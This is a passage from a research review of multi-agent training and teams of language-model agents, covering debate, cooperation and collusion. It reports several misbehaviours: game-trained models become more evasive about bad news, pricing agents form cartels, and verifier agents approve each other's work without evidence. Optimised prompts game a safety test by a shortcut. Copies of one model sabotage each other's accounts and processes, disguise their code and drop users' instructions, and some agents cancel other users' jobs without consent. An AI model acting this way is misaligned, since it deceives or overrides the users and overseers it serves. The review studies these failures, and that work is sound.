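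The choice of opponent also seems to matter. A model trained against a fixed Gemini opponent went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but it improved less on the reasoning benchmarks than the self-play model did. Liu and colleagues conclude that it learned to exploit one opponent's weaknesses. They also report that the self-play model won 50% to 52% of games against its own recent versions, which means its opponent stayed evenly matched, but two equally bad players would get the same result.

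MARSHAL adds a cooperative game. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an already post-trained model, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which partners give each other hints to help them play the right cards. The model improved by up to 28.7% on harder games it hadn't trained on. The researchers then tested it on seven mathematics and question-answering benchmarks in three settings: alone, in a debate between copies that argue for different answers, and in AutoGen, a system in which agents work on a problem together.

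| Setting | Qwen3-4B | Trained with SPIRAL | Trained with MARSHAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60.7% | 63.8% | 62.8% |
| Debate | 72.5% | 73.4% | 76.0% |
| AutoGen | 79.1% | 80.1% | 82.2% |

MARSHAL's model performed slightly worse than SPIRAL's when working alone but better when working with others, which suggests that it learned something about teamwork as well as reasoning. It also ignored its partners less often and strayed from the task less. In one case, it wrote that its partner might be unsure, because the partner had given an answer without the word that ends the conversation. The gains are modest, and the largest, a ten-point rise on the AIME mathematics contest, is fragile because it amounts to three more correct answers out of 30.

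Yuan and colleagues also trained models against fixed expert opponents. The model trained on Kuhn poker scored exactly zero on all five other games. Even careless play should score something, so this model had probably stopped producing valid moves.

### Games with hidden roles

Two-player games leave out much of social life, such as persuading a group or working out whom to trust. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on games in which a small hidden team tries to avoid detection by the majority. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves play against four villagers. Each night the werewolves kill a player, and one of the villagers, the seer, can check a player's identity. Each day the survivors talk and then vote to execute someone.

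The researchers started with an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B and first trained it to imitate winning players. They then used reinforcement learning with the result of the game as the main reward. The opponent was Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model.

| Stage | Wins on the three trained games | Wins on three held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33% | 39% |
| With a strategy guide written by GPT-5 | 42% | 43% |
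| After imitation | 57% | 40% |
| After reinforcement learning | 81% | 54% |

Imitation raised scores only on the games it covered. Reinforcement learning seemed to help on new games too, but that gain is much less reliable than it looks in the table. The reported version scored 54% on held-out games, an optimistic figure because the researchers chose that version by its results on those games. With 60 more training steps, the same run rose to 86% on trained games and fell to 45% on held-out ones. A second run of the same training reached 81% on trained games but only 38% on held-out ones, no better than the untrained model. Ten lighter runs averaged 46%.

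Self-play also had problems in these experiments. In the successful runs, only one player learned. Its teammates were fixed copies of the imitation-trained model, and the opponent never changed. Training the whole team worked as well on the games used in training but reached only about 47% on the held-out ones. Self-play across both teams did as well for 40 steps, but near step 90 it collapsed, and the model produced text until it hit the length limit.

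SPIRAL and MARSHAL had found fixed opponents worse. The experiments differ in the number of players, the strength of the opponent and the way they assign credit, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement. Fixed teammates may have helped because the other players didn't change while one player learned. But what the model learned about deceiving Gemma, its fixed opponent, didn't work on Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played against. The hidden side won 37.5% of games against Qwen both before and after reinforcement learning, while the majority side improved from 41% to 57%.

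The majority side learned to coordinate. Seers revealed their findings 63% of the time, up from 35%. In Werewolves, all the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, compared with 15 before reinforcement learning, and they won 36 of those 37. Less impressively, about half of the model's speeches partway through training were near copies of something another player had said.

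Researchers disagree about whether it is enough to reward only winning. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) treats reading other players and influencing their votes as separate training targets. Its model won 72% to 96% of its games on the good side, depending on the opponent. According to He and colleagues, that paper found that rewards for winning or losing don't reliably teach social deduction alone. Their own model had first imitated strong players, which may be why rewarding only winning was enough.

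### Models that reward one another

Unlike a game, a mathematics problem with no known answer has no rules that decide whether a model succeeded. The model can reward itself for agreeing with its own most common answer, but this also reinforces its confident mistakes. In *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), two different models provide each other's rewards. Each model answers the same problem 12 times. Model A earns a point for each answer that matches model B's most common answer, and B earns points from A's in the same way. The models never communicate or see each other's reasoning.

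Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified version of this. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that each model answers a certain question correctly. A model that rewards itself ends up always right if it starts above one half and always wrong if it starts below. When the two models reward each other, both end up right if

$$p_A + p_B > 1$$

and both end up wrong if the sum is less than 1. Suppose A is right 90% of the time on algebra and 20% on geometry, and B is the reverse. Alone, each would master one subject and lose the other. Together they master both, since 0.9 and 0.2 add up to 1.1. But the same rule can hurt the better model. If A starts at 0.6 and B at 0.3, A would have reached the right answer alone, and B drags it to the wrong one.

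Pairing works best when the models make different mistakes. Before training, two models from different families had one right answer and one wrong answer on about 30% of problems, compared with 19% to 25% for two copies of the same model. Rewording the questions for one model made the two models' answers differ even more. Across 12 training runs, the pairs that still disagreed more at the end of training had improved more.

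| Starting model | Type | Before training | Rewarded by its own majority | Rewarded by the other model | Rewarded for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Base | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Post-trained | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Post-trained | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

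The scores are averages over seven tests of mathematics, code and science. Surprisingly, training on another model's guesses worked slightly better than training on the correct answers. But the differences are small, and the paired models also trained on reworded questions, so this isn't a reason to stop using correct answers when they are available. There is stronger evidence that pairing makes training more stable. Late in training, models that rewarded themselves began to collapse, and the paired models finished about 22 points ahead of them on one mathematics test.

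### Teams without a leader

Agents in a team also have to work out what to tell each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that current agents work well when they can treat one another as tools but struggle as equals with no clear hierarchy. Jha and colleagues trained agents to work as equals. Their team consists of copies of one small model, with no leader, assigned roles or turn order. Each agent decides when to work, send a message or read its messages.

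On the number-sorting task, teams of four succeeded 93% of the time when every agent received the team's reward, and 35% of the time when agents were trained to imitate successful teams. When each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list, the success rate was 13%, because sending a number helped only the other agents and many stopped doing it.

The teams with a shared reward had settled on a routine in which each agent sent its number to everyone once, before reading anything. The researchers hadn't shown the model any examples of successful teams, although the prompt explained the task and included an example of a message to the whole team.

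This routine becomes harder as the team grows. If each number reaches a given agent with probability $q$, that agent has the full list with probability $q^{N-1}$ in a team of $N$. When $q$ is 90%, this is about 73% for four agents and 21% for sixteen. In teams of eight and twelve, the agents trained in teams of four still did far better than the alternatives, but every method struggled in teams of sixteen.

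A team also has to beat the same number of agents working separately. If one agent solves a problem with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ independent agents will solve it with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p$ at 30%, four agents would succeed 76% of the time without communicating. Jha and colleagues tested this on a maze of rooms in which any agent could find the exit alone. Six communicating agents beat six independent ones by about seven percentage points. Teams of four also did better than four independent agents, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The communicating agents claimed different branches and reported dead ends. Without messages, the agents tended to try the first door together and did badly when the exit was behind the third.

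These models are very small, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each version only once. But others can repeat the number-sorting experiment with the recipe in Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), which takes about five hours on two graphics processors and costs roughly $50. oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a summary of the recipe, reports that success rose from 6.6% to 82.3% over 75 updates while the tokens used per team fell by more than a third. An untrained team that was allowed eight attempts solved 37.5% of problems and used about 13 times as many tokens. A version of the recipe in Hugging Face's own training software had reached 60.9% on held-out problems after 50 updates.

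### Trained coordinators

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has a feature called Agent Swarm in its Kimi K2.5 model, in which a coordinator breaks a task into parts that can run at the same time and sends each part to a sub-agent. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* explains that the coordinator learns how to split up the work through reinforcement learning, whereas most systems follow a procedure that programmers have written. The sub-agents are not updated during this training, according to zndx's *K2.5 PARL Orchestrator*, the documentation of a project that copies the design.

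Freezing the helpers makes credit easier to assign, because only the coordinator changes. If a research task goes better after an update, the coordinator must have divided it better, written clearer instructions or been lucky. But a frozen helper can't learn to warn the coordinator when its instructions make no sense. Jha and colleagues discuss Avalon-M1, which trains the whole organisation on a collective reward but still builds in a chief executive that hires specialists. They note that it hasn't shown an advantage over independent attempts by a single agent trained with the same budget.

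A coordinator also suits products better than a leaderless team does, because a customer can give one agent the job and get one answer back. That agent can be an ordinary Assistant that has learned to delegate.

### Training agents to expose errors

Some earlier proposals set agents against each other to make their answers easier to trust. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two agents give competing answers to a question and take turns criticising each other, with a reward for the agent whose side a human judge prefers. A judge who can't check a thousand-step proof may still be able to check the one step that an opponent says is wrong. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

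"AI Safety via Debate" reports a very simple experiment in which a judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When two debaters arguing for different digits chose the pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random. The debaters were search programs, so the experiment tested the rules of debate without training a language model to follow them.

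In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael used self-play to train language models to debate questions about long texts. A language model acting as judge answered more accurately after reading debates between models trained to win. Training a single model to persuade the judge unopposed brought no such improvement, which suggests that the gain depended on having an opponent.

Prover-verifier games, which Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested in 2024, are meant to train a model to write solutions that people can check. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, is rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when it plays a "helpful" role and with incorrect ones when it plays a "sneaky" role. During training, the helpful solutions became easier for people with limited time to judge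 correctly, and the sneaky ones became harder. The experiment used problems with known answers, so it doesn't settle what to do when nobody knows the answer.

As training went on in the social games, hidden players told fewer outright falsehoods, which other players could check, and more often accused people they knew to be innocent. The share of their speeches containing such accusations rose from 22% to 40%. Under similar pressure, a debater might move from false statements to insinuations that nobody can disprove. The judge would then need to give no credit for unsupported accusations.

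### What happens to the Assistant

Most of these experiments, including MARSHAL and the social-games study, start from a model that has already been through post-training. Jha and colleagues call their starting point a base model, but they use Qwen's standard releases, which have also had post-training. In these cases, multi-agent training adds skills to an existing Assistant. The prompt assigns the model a player's role, much as a user might ask a chatbot to play a character. In the social-games study, a penalty for drift also kept the model close to the version trained by imitation.

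SPIRAL and Co-RL include base models, which gained 7 to 10.5 points on average, compared with 1.4 to 5.2 points for the post-trained models. For SPIRAL's base models, games replaced assistant training entirely. But Liu and colleagues tested these models on games and exam questions, so it is unknown how they would treat a user who asked for advice, or whether they had any stable character. Researchers could find out by measuring their position on the Assistant Axis, or by giving them the coin-flip test for preferences that carry over into the user's turn.

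Training on games can also change how an existing Assistant treats people. He and colleagues tested their model on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product it is selling. Imitating winning players reduced outright lies from 62% to 47% of conversations, and reinforcement learning reduced them to 31%. But evasive answers and partial concealment, a style of deception the model carried over from the games, rose from 27% to 45% during reinforcement learning, and the share of truthful conversations hardly changed.

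## Experiments on cooperation after joint training

Werewolves and similar games reward players for deceiving the other side, so it isn't surprising that a model trained on them becomes more evasive. Most dealings between agents are less hostile. For example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent both serve clients who want a sale but disagree about the price. Training on mixed-motive games of this kind could make agents cooperate more reliably or exploit others more effectively.

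### The prisoner's dilemma

In the best-known mixed-motive game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player's points depend on both choices.

| A player's own move | Points if the other cooperates | Points if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the other player cooperates with probability $p$. Cooperating earns $3p$ points on average, and defecting earns $5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$. Defecting therefore always earns more, by $1+p$ points. Two agents that each maximise their own points in a single round will both learn to defect, and will go from 3 points each to 1.

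Repetition lets players respond to each other's earlier moves. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 14 points and constant cooperation earns 30. Defecting only in the last round earns 32, so a known ending still leaves some temptation. If the game has no known ending and each round counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, constant cooperation beats constant defection when

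$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} > 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is, when } \gamma > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A player could also alternate, collecting 5 points and 0 in turn, and cooperation beats that only if $\gamma$ is above two thirds.

But mutual defection can persist even when the game is repeated. Cooperating with a player who always defects loses a point each round, so two constant defectors have no reason to change. Learning agents easily fall into this pattern because, early in training, an agent's moves depend little on what its partner did before. Defecting therefore raises an agent's score immediately, while tit-for-tat does so only once the partner has learned to respond to it.

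### How ordinary training makes models greedy

Language models might avoid this trap because they start with cooperative tendencies from human text and post-training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with up to eight billion parameters, using three two-player games of ten rounds each.

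One game was the prisoner's dilemma, with the points given above. The researchers labelled the moves A and B so that the models couldn't simply rely on text about the game from their training data. In another game, players divided hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item was worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and when the players requested more items than were available, the game split them in proportion to the requests.

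The third game, Trust-and-Split, added conversation. Each player privately received rock, paper or scissors. Ten coins were worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. The players exchanged messages and then said how many coins they wanted. If they tell the truth and give every coin to the winner, they earn a total of 100 points a round, or 50 each on average. If both ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5.

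The researchers trained each model against copies of itself, with its own points as the reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's score started above 1 point, the payoff for mutual defection, and gradually fell to that level. In the other games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before they settled into it, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

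Agents also learned to exploit a partner that never changed. Piche and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. More reasoning might have exposed the false claim, but the experiment shows that an agreeable model can be easy to exploit for a model that trains against it.

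### Advantage Alignment

To train agents that cooperate without being easy targets, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method developed for small networks. It changes the credit that an agent receives for each turn:

$$C_t = A_t + \beta\gamma\, B_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_k$$

Here $A_t$ is how much better turn $t$ worked out for the agent than the average over repeated games with the same starting conditions, and $B_t$ is the same measure for its partner. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term, and setting it to zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning. The sum is positive if the agent has recently done better than average, often because its partner treated it well. Training favours moves that help the partner when the sum is positive and moves that hurt the partner when it is negative.

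Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, and a cooperative move loses the agent 1 point but gains its partner 2. If the previous round went 2 points better than average for the agent, the move's credit is $-1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 2 \times 1.8 = 0.62$, so training makes the move more likely. If the previous round went 2 points worse than average, the credit is −2.62.

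The method assumes that the partner will increasingly choose the moves that earn it the most reward, so an agent that returns favours teaches its partner to do favours. An earlier method, LOLA, calculated how the partner's parameters would change, but the computing resources this takes grow with the square of the number of parameters, so it can't be used on language models.

The results for Trust-and-Split are averages over eight training runs of the Qwen model. "Greedy" agents trained on their own points, and "selfless" agents on both players' combined points.

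| Pairing | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Selfless with selfless | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Selfless with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with selfless | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Selfless agents do best among themselves but lose badly to greedy ones. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment do somewhat less well together than selfless agents, but are better protected against greedy ones. When the researchers trained a new agent to earn as much as it could against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because it earned little by being greedy.

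In the last row, Advantage Alignment agents exploited partners that never retaliated, and the pair's total fell from about 100 points to 82. The same thing happened when they divided items with an unconditional cooperator, earning 134 points to its 103. The method therefore produces good partners for agents that can retaliate, but an agent that always gives way would be better off with a selfless partner.

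Two of the eight runs behind the 41.6 average ended in greedy play, which implies that the other six averaged about 46. When the researchers applied the same method to Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. If $\beta$ is too large, agents can earn credit for turns that go badly for both players, because the extra term multiplies two advantages, and the product is positive when both are negative. The calculation also needs the partner's rewards during training, which competing companies would be unlikely to share.

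### Training with varied partners

Agents may not need to see each other's rewards to learn to cooperate if they train with enough different partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models (not language models) on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies chosen at random, and the researchers didn't tell it which kind of partner it had. These agents learned to cooperate, while agents that trained only against another learner, or that knew their partner's identity, learned to defect.

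Weis and colleagues traced how this happens. To do well against an unknown strategy, an agent has to work out how its partner plays and adapt during the game. This makes it vulnerable to extortion, in which a partner rewards it just enough that giving in is its best response. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of an adaptive agent learned to extort it. When two extorting agents then trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperating until both did. This cooperation depends on each side being able to pressure the other, so it doesn't protect a partner that can't.

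Language models also adapt within a conversation, so Weis and colleagues expect the method to carry over to them. Piche and colleagues' results with Qwen suggest that some variety among opponents isn't enough. When they removed the Advantage Alignment term but kept training agents against older copies of themselves, the agents became greedy in every run. Those copies may have been too similar to force the agents to work out whom they were playing.

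### Paying to protect someone else

In a team, it may be hard to tell who checked a plan and who skipped it, whereas both players in the prisoner's dilemma see what the other did. Economists call it moral hazard when effort is burdensome, hard to observe and mainly benefits others. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns this problem into a text game. Each agent must choose among several options whose values it can see, but one is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which, by giving up 0.10 points and the chance to earn 0.35 on its own work. It can then post an anonymous warning. Choosing the best safe option earns an agent 0.15, and each agent earns another 0.50 if everyone on the team does so.

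If two agents both check, they earn 0.55 each, compared with 0.35 if both do their own work. But an agent that checks gives up 0.45 for certain and gains 0.50 only if the rest of the team also succeeds. Checking therefore raises its expected earnings only if the rest of the team is more than 90% likely to succeed. In a pair, this means the partner has to be more than 90% reliable, while in a team of ten, each of the nine others would have to be almost 99% reliable.

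Malenfant first tested models that had not been trained on the game. Pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time, pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 78% of the time, and pairs of Fable 5 never did. None of the 14 open-weight models succeeded more than 28% of the time. When the team grew from two to ten, Opus's rate of checking fell from 90% to 15%, and its teams of six or more never succeeded. Sol still checked 96% of the time in teams of ten. Those teams succeeded 69% of the time, which is about the chance that all ten models would check if each did so independently.

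A separate test paired each agent with a scripted partner, varied the agent's share of the team reward, and told the agent to maximise its own payoff. Sol always checked when this slightly raised its payoff and never when it lowered it, even slightly. When checking would lower their own payoff, Opus still checked 46% of the time and Fable 98%. All three understood the payoffs perfectly, and Fable often explained that it was giving up a small gain to prevent an unsafe choice. Sol was the best team player in the full game, but it stopped helping as soon as its instructions and payoff favoured doing so. A high team score is therefore weak evidence that an agent would help when helping lowers its own payoff.

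Training improved the scores in misleading ways. Training SmolLM3-3B to imitate scripted examples of cooperation raised its success rate from 1% to 65%. The same training led Qwen3-0.6B to check about 75% of the time, but the other agent used a warning in only 6% of opportunities, so its teams almost never succeeded. Malenfant also used GEPA, a program that rewrites a model's prompt to raise its score. GEPA raised Muse Spark 1.1's success rate from 22% to 100%, while checking fell from 51% to 0.3%.

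The rewritten prompts relied on a shortcut. In that version of the game, the most valuable option was always the unsafe one, so players could identify it without checking. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when the least valuable option became the unsafe one. With its original prompt, Muse succeeded in 89% and 100% of those games, respectively.

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, presents several versions of each case that look identical but have different unsafe options. It credits checking only when doing so improves the result in every version. With prompts chosen this way, Muse always checked and succeeded, with or without the pattern.

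### When cooperation is collusion

Two firms can also cooperate by keeping their prices high, at their customers' expense. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices for one of two competing firms. They varied the rival it trained against, then paired the trained agent with a copy of itself. To see whether the copies would punish cheating, they duplicated a running market, forced one firm to cut its price by 10%, and compared the other firm's response with its behavior in the undisturbed market.

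| Rival during training | What the agent learned | Profit with its copy, relative to ordinary competition | Response to a 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | A fixed markup | About the same | None |
| A tit-for-tat firm | To keep prices high | 1.50 times | None |
| A firm that often undercuts | To copy the rival's last price | 1.49 times | Matches it |

Profits alone can't distinguish the last two pairs. Agents trained against tit-for-tat had learned to avoid punishment but not to punish others, so a firm could gain by undercutting them. In the main run with the undercutting rival, the agents matched the price cut and made it unprofitable. No one had trained them to collude, and they formed a cartel only with copies of themselves. Copies could meet in a real market if competing firms bought the same model.

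This enforcement was fragile. It occurred in four of nine training runs, and even in those, price cuts of up to 5% were profitable. The experiment shows that training can produce a cartel by accident, but it doesn't indicate how often this would happen with commercial agents, because the models were tiny and the market had only two firms.

The agents enforced the cartel by playing tit-for-tat, copying the other side's last move. Advantage Alignment agents behave in much the same way in the prisoner's dilemma, where it looks like good behaviour because nobody else is affected. None of the games that Piche and colleagues used includes an outsider whom the players' cooperation could harm.

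Agents assigned to check each other's work can also collude. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *PROVE* that rewarding correct verdicts favours approving work without the required evidence. Rewarding the use of evidence instead cut such mutual approvals from 65% to 1% of episodes.

### From pairs to populations

The experiments with pairs suggest that whether agents restrain one another depends on the rewards and on who the partners are. Some people hope that such restraint would make a population of agents safer than a single assistant, but one uncooperative partner can be enough to end cooperation. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models always cooperated with one another in the prisoner's dilemma, but every pairing with a particular eight-billion-parameter model ended in mutual defection. Defecting was a sensible response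 to a defector, but both models did worse than if they had cooperated.

Larger groups also make retaliation less precise. In a public goods game, players can put points into a shared pot, which grows before being split equally among everyone. *The Memory Curse* (2026) uses a version with three players and a pot that grows by half. Each point contributed returns half a point to every player, so the contributor loses half a point and the group gains half a point overall. A player who stops contributing to punish one free-rider also hurts the third player. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round, so they can't tell whom to punish.

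People deal with this partly through reputation and institutions. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) points to indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others, and to experiments where letting people sanction one another protected a shared resource. Two-player games leave out these mechanisms, so their results may underestimate how well a population could control a greedy agent. But punishing others usually makes the punisher worse off, so everyone has a reason to let somebody else do it. The Centre for Human Progress's *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), a plan for research on these mechanisms, adds that sanctions can sustain harmful norms as easily as useful ones.

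There is little evidence yet on training in larger societies. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) repeatedly trained agents in a simulated New York, where other agents tried to manipulate them. The training produced "limited but fragile gains" in selective cooperation and other measures, and the agents remained vulnerable to sustained manipulation. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) argues from theory and small networks that a social environment aligns agents only to the extent that it rewards appropriate conduct. A developer who trains a population must therefore decide what good conduct is, as the developer of a single assistant does, and also ensure that the other agents reward it. Researchers could test this by adding an outsider to the two-player games, such as a customer who pays for whatever the agents agree on. They could then measure whether training that makes the agents better partners leaves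 the customer worse off.

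## Observations of assistant models working in teams

Developers usually build a team of agents without training its members together. They run several copies of a finished assistant, give each a role in its prompt and add a way to exchange messages. Each copy learned in post-training to serve one user. Companies publish little about their training methods, so outsiders can't rule out that a commercial model has had some multi-agent training, but the researchers who studied such teams added none.

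### Tools and peers

In an August 2026 study of agent groups, Anthropic found that agents work better as one another's tools than as peers. An agent uses another as a tool when it sends a well-defined request and gets back an answer or a file, much as a user does with an assistant. A peer stays for the whole project, has its own goals and doesn't take orders.

Searching for security flaws is an easy task for a team, because one agent's failure doesn't affect another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while separate agents with assigned sections of code found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of them were outside the sections assigned to the separate agents. Within those sections,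 the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the methods complement each other.

Groups did much worse at writing a fantasy game, where each agent's code had to work with everyone else's. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, but few became part of the game. Changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent worked in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Prescribing roles or naming one agent chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. All five models are assistants, so the differences between them must come from something else, such as general ability or details of their training.

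### Agents that choose alike

Copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". When agents had to share a system with limited bandwidth and couldn't coordinate, they all flooded it with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

When agents all make the same choice, the group can do worse even if each choice is reasonable. Suppose ten agents choose between two services with room for five each, and every agent is equally likely to choose either. If they choose independently, the services will handle about 8.8 of the ten requests on average. If they all make the same choice, the services will handle only five. A single agent's choices over many rounds would look the same in both cases.

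*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested five models in groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight requests. The agents left capacity unused with all five models. In some groups, all nine agents saw the same random number in their prompts, and in others each saw a different one. The overall set of numbers was the same, and agents chose each service at nearly the same rate, but with GPT's Sol and Gemini, the groups with different numbers wasted much less capacity.

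People seem to vary more than agents. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and agents chose routes after receiving the same warning. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, and no agent did. Mixed groups had lower total costs than groups made up only of agents. But when agents were in the majority, they had higher costs than the people, so someone who delegated the choice to an agent could be worse off even though the group did better.

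Acting alike can also help sellers at their customers' expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same amount, with instructions to maximise their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. These assistants kept prices high without extra training, unlike the tiny pricing models in the cartel experiment, which had learned to do so in training.

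### Unshared facts and turf wars

Anthropic also asked groups of four agents to make decisions, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts, which together showed which option was better. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Human groups make the same mistake, relying on the facts everyone already knows.

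More trust between agents would help here, but it would hurt in another of Anthropic's tests, in which one of an agent's four sources sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. So a prompt that simply makes agents more or less trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other.

The worst behaviour occurred when agents had incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs and disguised their own code as someone else's. Across 120 runs per model, most conflicts between copies of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus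 4.6 ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out.

Agents that reach a truce can still fail their users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losing agents dropped their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust had considered which tests would look neutral while favouring Rust. Some agents did better by cleaning up the damage and asking a person to decide.

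### One agent each, or one for everyone

Conflicts like this will become more common if everyone has their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each agent served one user. The 77 scenarios covered four environments: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to get changes into a software release, patients competing for clinic appointments, and friends placing a group order or booking.

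The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, then Claude Sonnet 5. For the budget and the release, the score is the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. For the clinic, it is how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient they displaced was rebooked.

| Shared resource | One coordinator | One agent per user | One agent per user, with the strongest fix |
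|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not 16 |
| Software release | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% | 97% / 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% | 95% / 92% |

In the group orders, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed for different reasons. In the budget scenarios, many agents never did anything. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes in which this happened usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, so a team could score well even when its agents did things that individual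 users would resent.

At the clinic, agents often failed to act on what they knew. Some scenarios spread the facts about a patient's condition over several calls. In those scenarios, at least one agent knew all the facts by the end for 80% of the patients Opus 5 failed to book in time. Messages didn't help, and Opus 5 teams did better without them (81% without, 69.5% with), perhaps because agents could already share notes on each patient.

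The fixes were specific to each task. The budget teams needed an extra agent, with no jobs of its own, to rank everyone's work by value. The release teams did best when they knew the release manager's priorities and a lead began by dropping the least important change. Clinic agents improved when instructed not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to use information from relatives' calls and to book before ending the call. The coordinator's clinic scores come from runs without these instructions, so they don't show that a team is better than a coordinator given the same instructions.

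Having a lead agent made no difference to the group orders. The special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for the agent to read it before ordering. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the block. That part of the failure was due as much to how the software delivered messages as to the model.

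A coordinator also sees every user's request from the start, so its advantage comes partly from having all the information and partly from avoiding teamwork. Even a very cooperative team would have to work to make up for starting without that information. Sometimes no coordinator is possible, because the users belong to different companies or never agreed to share one.

### Why a safety lead helped

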